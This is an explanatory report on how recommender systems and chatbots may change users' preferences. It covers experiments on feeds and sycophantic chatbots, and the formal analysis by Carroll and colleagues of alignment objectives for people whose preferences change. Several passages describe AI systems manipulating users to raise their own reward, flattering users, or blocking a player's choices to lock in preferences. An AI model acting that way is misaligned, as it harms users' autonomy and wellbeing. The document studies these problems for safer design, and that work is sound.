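rescaled to length 1. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far. Suppose the app keeps showing Ana one columnist whom she likes at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and $\eta$ is 0.1. Her liking reaches 0.83 after ten columns and 0.97 after twenty.

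She would eventually rate almost any columnist she mildly likes just as highly, so high ratings are poor evidence that the system found a good match. When a platform has fewer items than users, groups of users with similar tastes converge on the same item, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

One proposal is to reward a system for keeping people's preferences close to where they began. Always showing the available item closest to a person's original taste fails, because their taste drifts to that item. Showing a random mixture of items can work. If Ana's taste lies halfway between two fairly similar columnists, showing each of them half the time pulls her equally in both directions. The guarantee that this works assumes that people become less easily influenced over time and that the system knows, or can work out, their original taste. Whether the original taste deserves protection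 is a separate question.

### Boredom and a return to normal

Suppose the app keeps showing sport to a user who doesn't like it. Dean and Morgenstern's model predicts that the user will dislike it more. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) models three well-known psychological effects and gets different predictions. Under mere exposure, the user comes to like sport more as it becomes familiar. Under operant conditioning, the result depends on whether the stories are better or worse than the user expected. Under hedonic adaptation, the user's preference returns to a baseline after any change.

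Experiments have found that seeing something repeatedly can either increase or reduce how much people like it. In one study covered by Curmei and colleagues, people rated the design of a made-up product about 0.2 points more attractive on a seven-point scale each additional time they saw it. In another, people's happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points out of 100 over three 15-second viewings. Neither experiment resembles months of using a news app.

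In an invented example of how the two pulls might combine, Ana's baseline liking for politics is 0.6. Each day an all-politics feed moves her liking a tenth of the way towards 1, while boredom moves it three tenths of the way back to 0.6. Her liking settles at 0.7, and it returns to 0.6 if the feed becomes varied again. Her liking rises at first, as it does in the models that run to extremes, so a short experiment could easily fail to distinguish the two kinds of model.

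Curmei and colleagues argue that models should pass a plausibility check, and that a model in which people end up choosing one kind of content almost every time is unlikely to match real behaviour. They don't claim that their own models fit recommender data.

Kalimeris and colleagues tried reducing repeated exposure on Facebook's video service. Videos with borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed, made up on average more than 25% of what some people saw over a week. For about 37,000 of these people, the system cut such videos' ranking scores to a tenth, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

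So showing people less of what they seem to want doesn't necessarily reduce engagement. The experiment doesn't tell us whether their taste had changed. In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a summary for Facebook, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) mention two possible problems. A system may amplify interactions that never reflected what the user wanted, or the user may have drifted towards harmful content. Either problem could explain the extra engagement, and so could boredom.

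### What choices alone cannot reveal

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on what anyone can learn by watching people choose. They study errors in how people perceive outcomes, not changes in taste, but in both cases more than one explanation fits the logged choices.

In their model, a user repeatedly picks from several options, each of which turns out well with a fixed probability. The user learns from experience by Thompson sampling. The observer sees the picks but not the outcomes. A user with a fixed perceptual bias recognises a good outcome with probability $u$ and mistakes a bad one for a good one with probability $v$, whatever they expected. An option that turns out well with probability $\mu$ then seems to do so with probability

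$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

Suppose Ana listens to two podcasts, one with good episodes 80% of the time and the other 40%. She overlooks half of the good episodes but never mistakes a bad one for a good one, so the podcasts seem good to her 40% and 20% of the time. Ben has no bias, but his two podcasts are good only 40% and 20% of the time. If they start with the same beliefs, every sequence of choices is as likely from Ana as from Ben, so no amount of data on their choices will tell them apart. In the researchers' simulations, classifiers trained on such histories, up to 800 choices long, were right 50% of the time.

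An observer who could also see the outcomes could tell Ana from Ben. In this example, the better podcast still looks better despite the bias, so the bias matters little to an app that only needs to rank the two. The difference between Ana and Ben matters if the designers want to know how well the podcasts serve Ana, or whether to find better ones or help her notice what she is missing.

### How confirmation bias traps a user

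The distortion from confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. In one of Biechy and colleagues' simulations, a user who expects an option to turn out well half the time notices a quarter of its bad outcomes, while one who expects it to turn out well 90% of the time notices 1%. A few good experiences therefore make the user less likely to notice later bad ones, which raises their confidence further, until they stop trying anything else.

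They prove that a user who starts with a certain amount of doubt about the alternatives has some chance of staying with a worse option forever. The theorem shows only that this chance is above zero, but in simulations it was often large. In one, the two options turned out well 30% and 70% of the time, and users began with strong doubts about the better one. About 79% of biased users never left the worse option and perceived every outcome as good. In another, with four options and 1,000 rounds, the average biased user's loss relative to always choosing the best option was 17 times that of an unbiased user.

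An observer can expose this bias by making the favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures distinguishes the two users as reliably as the observer wants, if the bias is strong enough or the user is already confident enough. The test can't distinguish Ana from Ben, because both recognise a forced failure as a failure. A run of guaranteed good episodes would in principle distinguish them, since Ana would miss half, but no app can guarantee that someone will enjoy an episode.

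| Kind of bias | Can choices alone reveal it? | Can forced failures reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed perceptual bias | No, as the proof shows | No, if the user never mistakes bad for good; otherwise unknown |
| Confirmation bias | Unknown | Yes, under the conditions above |

All of this holds only within the model. Real people have habits, changing goals and biases that come and go, and they may not learn by anything like Thompson sampling. The simulations of the test also used a very strong bias. Under the researchers' chosen starting beliefs and settings, a biased user would at first notice only about one in 3,600 failures. The test still worked for considerably weaker biases, but 600 rounds were not enough for the weakest ones.

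### Making someone's experience worse as a test

In these simulations, it took 16 rounds to tell the two kinds of user apart with 90% reliability when the observer forced users to keep choosing the failing option. When users could choose freely, it took 27 rounds, and an unbiased user experienced 9.6 failures on average. Biased users, whom the test is supposed to help, would experience many more because they keep returning to the sabotaged option.

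Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for a real service and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. A news app would have to show Ana bad articles by a columnist she trusts. If she stopped reading the columnist, she would have learned something false, and if she kept reading, the app might label her biased when she had good reason to trust the writer. A chatbot would have to give wrong answers on purpose, which could do serious harm if the question was about medicine or money.

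Milder versions already exist, such as the Google experiment that hid part of a video catalogue from some users. Withholding a service is easier to defend than faking its results, because nobody forms a false belief. People should still agree to it beforehand, be able to leave, and learn afterwards what the researchers changed. Knowing about the test may alter how they behave, but if every group gets the same explanation, comparing the groups is still fair. When researchers suspect confirmation bias, showing people real evidence they can check is safer than staging failures, and it helps those whose belief is wrong.

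### Experiments on confiding in chatbots

Random assignment avoids much of this difficulty because it changes what people experience without deceiving them. In 2026, two research teams used it to test whether talking to a chatbot about personal matters changes whom people want to talk to.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of the 529 people who had talked to a chatbot wanted a chatbot for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a human.

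The gap appeared both among people who had first chosen a chatbot and among those who had first chosen a human. Before the conversation, 68% of the chatbot group and 62% of the human group had chosen a chatbot. The chatbot conversation therefore raised the share by about two percentage points, while the human conversation lowered it by about 17. Most of the difference came from people discovering that they were willing to talk to a stranger. This fits their ratings, which show that they found their human partners much less judgemental than they had expected.

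The assignment was not perfectly random either, because the survey moved people to the chatbot group if it found no human partner within three minutes. Everyone answered the final question straight after the conversation, so the effect might have faded by the next day.

The same team ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose to talk to a human.

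| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, start to end | Would choose a human, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| No set topic | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day and barely changed, so familiarity with the chatbot can't explain the result. The content of the conversations seems to matter. The drop in choosing a human was clearly larger in the personal group than in the non-personal group, but the difference between the group with no set topic and the non-personal group could have been due to chance.

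However, the personal and non-personal groups already differed by 11 percentage points at the start. Chance would rarely produce such a gap in groups of roughly equal size. It may have arisen because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled met the conditions for the final analysis, which included finishing the daily tasks. The researchers adjusted for people's initial preference for AI, but this can't correct for every way in which those who stayed might differ between groups. The study had no group without a chatbot, and nobody checked whom participants actually confided in.

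A change in choice may also come from better information. Someone who tries a chatbot and finds it more supportive than expected has corrected a belief but may still want the same thing from a conversation. In the shorter experiments, people rated the chatbot's emotional support about one point higher after using it. Neither study separates such learning from a change in what people value.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

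In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked situations where the user might be acting unwisely, so that agreement could do harm.

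In the weekly surveys, users of the sycophantic version were on average nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among users of the neutral version, or 0.19 standard deviations. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version, at 5.51 against 5.70, or 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with others, and there was no detectable effect on three of the study's four main outcomes: how well users felt other people understood them, their intellectual humility and their opinion of themselves.

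The shift in advice-seeking appeared in the first week and then persisted, with little sign of further growth. Of the reactions to individual conversations, only feeling understood by the chatbot grew over time, and it also grew with the neutral version. The group without a chatbot took only the first and last surveys, so its results can't show whether satisfaction fell below what it would have been without a chatbot. The reported differences in satisfaction and advice-seeking are between two styles of chatbot.

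Dropout was much lower than in the OpenAI study. Of the participants with a chatbot, 84% completed every session, and this rate was similar across the three versions. The measures were still self-reports, and none were taken weeks or months after participants stopped using the chatbot.

In a separate experiment by the same team, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best than to say its advice was most useful. A developer who learned from such choices would tend to select the style that brought people closest to treating a chatbot like a friend in the three-week study. None of these chatbots learned from its users during the study, so the experiments cover only the effect on people, not the rest of the feedback loop.

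### Experiments on video and social feeds

The evidence on political feeds is less consistent. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from sets of recommendations. Each set of four had either three videos on the same side as the last one watched or two on each side. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

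The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. The first video did have some effect on moderates, so the surveys could detect at least some change. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say their results do not rule out long-term effects or effects on small, vulnerable groups. The experiments are evidence against the idea that a few slanted recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people.

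A longer study also found no effect. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their attitudes didn't measurably change. Gauthier and colleagues argue that such a result can mislead, because switching an algorithm off doesn't undo any effects it has already had.

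Their experiment on X, where only switching the algorithm on moved attitudes, fits this argument. The comparison for switching it off included about 3,760 people, three times as many as the other, so a lack of data does not explain why it found no effect. But the people who started on X's chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and made up only about a quarter of users. They may be easier for the algorithm to influence, or may have had more to learn from it. A cleaner test would start with new users.

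The result also depends on what researchers measure. The X experiment changed opinions on current events but not party allegiance, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that opinions on current events are less rigid. They also cite a study that used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds, which did change how those people felt about the other party. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert notes that this study took place in the most heated phase of the 2024 election campaign, when people may have been unusually sensitive, and that it measured only short-term effects.

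These experiments suggest that what people see can change some attitudes and choices within weeks, but that firm political loyalties are hard to change. They provide little evidence about personalisation itself, because none of them gave one group a system adapted to each person and another group the same system without the adaptation. The YouTube-style experiments varied the slant, the X experiment varied the whole algorithm, and the chatbot studies varied the partner, topic or style.

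### A test that could isolate the effect

Suppose the developers of Ana's news app want to know whether personalisation changes readers' interest in politics. A sound test could work like this.

1. **Recruit newcomers and measure them first.** People who have used the app for a year may already have changed. Before they open it, each person picks articles from a fixed list with equal numbers on every topic, in random order, and answers a few questions about their interests.
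2. **Assign them at random to three groups.** One gets the personalised app. Another gets the app without personalisation, for instance with each reader receiving a feed the system built for some other participant, so that both groups see the same mix of articles overall. The third doesn't get the app for the first three months. Comparing the first two groups isolates personalisation, and comparing the last two shows the effect of using the app at all.
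3. **Measure again outside the app.** After three months, everyone repeats the task with new articles, no predicted ratings and no view of their earlier answers. Taps inside the app won't do, because the groups have had different things to tap on.
4. **Wait, then repeat.** For the next two months everyone gets the same varied feed, followed by a last measurement. A difference that disappears was probably a passing mood or habit, while one that remains is better evidence of a preference shift.

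The non-personalised group is essential because repeated use alone can change how people behave, as it did in the Google DeepMind experiment on personalised advice. Hiding earlier answers also matters, because the PRISM participants who confirmed their wishes from two years earlier could see the old text.

An effect that lasts through the waiting period may be due to the app's settings. On X, people kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. If Ana still follows five political commentators, her feed will differ from everyone else's. The developers could clear the followed accounts for a random half of each group. If the difference between the groups lasts only among readers whose followed accounts were kept, the app is maintaining it. If it lasts in both halves, it has become part of what readers want.

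To separate taste from belief, the surveys should also ask what people expect from each kind of article, such as whether science stories are hard to follow. If Ana now avoids science because she wrongly thinks it is too technical, a few good science articles might bring her back.

The effects in these studies were small, so the test has to be large. Researchers need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the size found with the sycophantic chatbot. For a difference of 0.12, the size of the shift in political attitudes on X, they need about 1,100 per group. They should follow up everyone they assigned, including those who stopped using the app, because people who dislike the feed's effect on them may be the first to leave. They should also decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter. Otherwise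 they could report "no detectable effect" from a study that could not have detected one.

Even a large study can miss harm to a few people. If personalisation shifted 2% of readers by one standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 39,000 people per group. It is more practical to name the groups that might be at risk before the study starts, recruit enough people from each, and analyse each group separately.

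## Deciding which preferences the system should serve

Even if a well-run test showed that personalisation had made Ana keener on politics, the news app's developers would still have to decide whether to do anything about it. When she signed up, Ana might have been dismayed at what she reads now, but today she enjoys her feed and doesn't want to go back. Developers who want to give Ana what she wants may have to choose between her earlier preferences and her current ones.

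Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out this choice mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. At each step $t$ the system takes an action $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$, which leads to a new situation $s_{t+1}$, and a fixed function $R$ scores the result. In their version the scoring function, $R_\theta$, can change with $\theta$, which stands for everything about the person that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can alter $\theta$.

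The same action may now get a high score under one $\theta$ and a low score under another, so "maximise the person's reward" is no longer a complete instruction. One way to complete it is to score each step by the person's preferences at that step:

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H),$$

where $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the system plans for. Using $\theta_0$ in every term serves the person as they were at the start. Using $\theta_H$ in every term serves the person as they are at the end.

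### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state when the system stops showing it. In his natural state, he scores being shown the content at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown the content at 100.

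Suppose the system maximises rewards as Bob feels them at the time. Showing the content at every step gives a reward of $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at each later one, a total of $100H-200$ over $H$ steps. Doing nothing gives $10H$. Over two steps, doing nothing gives 20 and showing the content gives 0. Over three, doing nothing gives 30 and showing the content gives 100, and the gap widens with each further step. The system therefore influences Bob over any horizon longer than two steps, although he objects at the outset. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

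Adding the scores assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, and nobody knows how to establish that. This weakens a possible defence of the objective, that if the numbers are right, Bob's later enjoyment outweighs his first objection. If the original Bob knew how the system worked, he could also score the content at minus a million to protect himself, and the conspiracy theorist could raise his own score in reply.

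The same paper has a case that is harder to defend. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, the person scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers inaction both before and after, but over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 185. The system therefore chooses influence, which the person never prefers, because the person scores both options higher after being influenced.

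### Serving the first self or the last

Serving only Bob's initial preferences solves the problem if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content. If he happens to lose interest, the system will draw him back, because it still uses his earlier preferences to judge what is good for him. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every so often may not fix this, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to remain one.

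A system can lock in a person's initial preferences by actively blocking experiences that would change them. The paper describes a robot helping someone in a cooking video game. The player initially cares about delivering finished dishes, but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that serves the initial preference has a reason to block the player's way to the onions, even when using them would raise the score.

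Serving a person's initial self can also push them away from it. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him when he is miserable.

Serving the final self has a different weakness in that it rewards influence even over a single step. If the system shows Bob conspiracy content just once, his changed self scores that step at 100. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to standard RLHF, in which annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. The comparison is loose because it treats each word of the answer as a step that can change the reader's mind.

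### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight objectives, each of which is effectively a view of what it means to align a system with a person whose preferences change.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Changes that make later moments score higher | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
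| Final reward | The person at the end | Changes that produce a self who approves of what happened | Influences Bob even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Whatever serves the original preferences, including keeping them fixed | Locks people in, and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Changes that those selves would favour | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
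| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided preferences develop as they would without the system | None | Rules out helpful influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Changes that pay off at once | Chooses clickbait, and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers right, such as a fully informed one | Whatever that self favours | Someone has to pick that self, and may pick badly |
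| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Only changes that leave no self worse off than inaction would | Often allows nothing except inaction |

ParetoUD, the authors' own proposal, requires that each possible self expects at least as much total reward from the policy as from a system that does nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD then lets the system encourage either career. For Bob, whose two selves flatly disagree, it only allows the system to do nothing.

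### What a shorter horizon can and can't prevent

A system that plans over two steps doesn't influence Bob, which suggests that keeping horizons short can prevent some influence. A system that looks five steps ahead can't form a plan that takes ten, and a plan that reduces reward at first may not have time to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues also prove a result about long horizons in simple settings, where there are two possible sets of preferences, outcomes are predictable and a change in preferences can't be reversed. If the average reward after the change would exceed the best average available without it, maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon always favours influence.

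But a short horizon also hides the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets a tap now but loses the reader's trust afterwards, so a system that optimises only for the next step will show it. A longer horizon may prevent this, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could also reward a system for building up compulsive use, a strategy that a system with a short horizon could not learn.

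It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a video service predicts how long the user will watch over the whole session after each possible recommendation, shows the video with the highest prediction, and retrains on the results. It never plans beyond the next video. But each new prediction reflects what the latest policy will recommend afterwards, so videos that lead to long sessions gradually score higher. If the predictions are accurate and conditions are stable, this cycle converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

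### The argument that no objective is satisfactory

The paper's case against a general solution runs roughly as follows.

1. People's preferences change, and the systems they use can change them. The experiments on feeds and chatbots support this for at least some attitudes and choices.
2. When a person's possible selves disagree about what the system should do, no single policy is best by all their standards. An objective must then favour some selves or look for something that all of them can accept.
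3. Objectives that favour some selves reward influence that seems plainly wrong in certain situations, such as Bob's or Derek's.
4. Objectives that forbid influence, or that let any self veto it, often permit only inaction. They give up much of what people want from a tutor or a therapy chatbot.
5. The scores alone don't reveal which influence is acceptable.

It follows that designers have to make a moral judgement about influence, and can't leave it to a formula.

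The fifth premise rests on a variation of Bob's story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. The numbers in her case are the same as in Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy content, but an objective based only on the numbers must treat the two alike.

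One reply is that the numbers omit relevant facts. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, so a designer could judge each outcome by what Bob would think if his beliefs were correct. That helps with Bob, but two versions of Diana could agree on every fact and still disagree about exercise. The numbers also omit consent. Diana may have hired the trainer to push her when she is tired, while Bob made no such request. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express a wish about how one's own preferences should change. Adding such wishes to the model would probably separate many good cases from bad ones, but not all. In another of the paper's examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger, so she has consented both to the refusal and to the order.

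The third premise is also unproven. The authors show that particular objectives fail in small invented examples, which doesn't prove that every possible objective must fail, and they say only that a neat solution may not exist. They are fairly hopeful that AI systems might still make acceptable trade-offs without an ideal objective. They note that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, in ways most of us find acceptable, without a theory of which self counts, and that societies hold elections even though mathematicians have proved that no voting rule has every desirable property.

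This seems a good reason to keep building tutors and trainers, but it is less reassuring about a news app. A friend who pushes too hard can see the other person's reaction and has little to gain, whereas a platform applies one trade-off to millions of people and may earn money from the influence. The paper itself warns about that commercial pressure.

### What holds attention and what people endorse

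Ana can also want conflicting things at the same moment. She may tap on a celebrity scandal while wishing she were reading about the budget. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Taps mostly reflect immediate wants.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually want to read with recommendations based on what they would ideally want to read. They had 898 people rate 52 articles on both measures, then trained models to predict each rating from a person's reactions to other articles. They recommended one article to each of 6,488 new people, choosing it by actual preference, by ideal preference or at random. The main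 comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed.

Of the people offered the article they actually wanted, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those offered the ideal one. They also enjoyed it more, by half a point on a seven-point scale. But people who read the ideal article felt better off (3.91 against 3.20) and rated their time as better spent (4.26 against 3.87). They would also pay about 19% more per month for the service.

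These results come from one article and from answers given straight afterwards, so the study measured whether people felt better off rather than whether they were. Everyone also had to read the recommended article, including those who had turned it down. On a real platform, the 60% who turned down the ideal article would have got nothing from it.

Real feeds show a similar gap. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Users said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. They rated the algorithm's posts very slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but its political posts lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's posts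 also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24).

The team then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 posts by their answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so what people endorse on reflection can be one-sided too. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. That rule may be reasonable, but it adds the designer's judgement about what people ought to see to the user's own.

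One-sidedness may not be inevitable. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered ones did, but contained a similar amount of material from opposing viewpoints. Both studies re-ranked a small set of posts, so a platform with millions to choose from could get a different result. Nobody in the Twitter study used the re-ranked feed, so it can't show whether people would have kept using it.

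### User controls and repeated questions

The most direct remedy is to let Ana say what her feed should contain, but the result depends on how the app asks. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds built from an interview about what each person wanted with feeds built from structured manual settings. Participants preferred the interview feed to a baseline feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, and were otherwise neutral. For the manual settings feed, the split was 33% to 28%, which showed no detectable preference. Manual settings may therefore give Ana control in principle without improving her feed much.

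People use controls far less often than they tap, and Milli and colleagues give this as one reason engagement still dominates rankings. Platforms also have a financial reason to favour time spent, although some have found that using survey answers in rankings improves retention.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to stop their opinions drifting. When everybody else is passive, a user who gradually clicks less limits the drift better than one who ignores a fixed share of recommendations. This puts the work on the user and makes the data less reliable, because the app will probably record a story that Ana skipped to protect her opinions as one she disliked.

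A setting that Ana chose last year may no longer suit her, so the app should ask again. But a new answer is hard to interpret. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair of patients came up again, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others changed their answers more or less at random.

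Someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time will contradict themselves on 18% of repeat questions without having changed their mind. If each slip is independent, though, three unusual answers in a row will happen by chance only once in a thousand times. The app should therefore wait for a new answer to recur on different days before it rebuilds Ana's feed. This test separates change from noise, but it doesn't show whether the person changed their mind independently or because of the feed, so Bob would pass it easily even though he is locked in.

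*Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, recommends that developers look at outcomes days or weeks after a conversation, such as less regret, progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. Regret has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because a system could influence users so that they regret nothing. Accuracy is a better safeguard because someone other than the user can check it.

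### Limits and penalties on influence

Another approach is to accept that a system will change people and try to keep the change small. Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should govern how preferences develop, so that changes are based on sound knowledge, are endorsed by the person on reflection and stay within bounds. The bounds need to limit the total change as well as each step, because an app that could move Ana's liking for politics by at most half a percentage point a day could still move it by 45 points in 90 days. Requiring her endorsement protects her only if the app hasn't already influenced how she judges the change.

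To enforce a bound, developers have to estimate how far a policy will shift people's preferences, preferably before they release it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a method for estimating this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

1. Train a model on past logs to infer people's preferences from their choices and predict how those preferences will develop.
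2. Use it to simulate how people would change under the new policy.
3. Compare the result with changes that seem safe. The paper uses two baselines: no change from the initial preferences, and the change that would happen if the recommendations were random.
4. Train the policy on engagement plus the value its recommendations would have had under each baseline.

Suppose Ana now values a politics story at 0.9 and a science story at 0.6. She would have valued them at 0.2 and 0.7 when she started using the system, and at 0.3 and 0.7 if she had been shown a random feed. Politics ranks first on engagement alone, but science ranks first, by 2.0 to 1.4, if all three scores count equally.

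The team tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could inspect.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

When the long-horizon system was trained with full knowledge of how users change, the penalty reduced its engagement by 30% and kept users much closer to both baselines. The penalty also worked when the system had to learn from logs how users change. The learned model overestimated the value of the system without a penalty, giving 1.28 instead of −0.08 under initial preferences and 2.05 instead of −1.09 under random-feed preferences, but it still ranked the penalised system higher. The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation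 would increase engagement, and real people's preferences will be harder to predict.

Even with a perfect prediction, the developers would still have to choose a baseline. Penalising any move away from Ana's initial tastes brings back a mild form of lock-in, and would count against the app even if good reporting had given her a love of science. A random feed isn't neutral either, since random recommendations also drove interests to extremes in simulations by Jiang and colleagues. The authors suggest treating a large departure from the safe changes as a reason to investigate. The developers could then delay a release until they have found out what is changing people's tastes and asked some of those people whether they mind.
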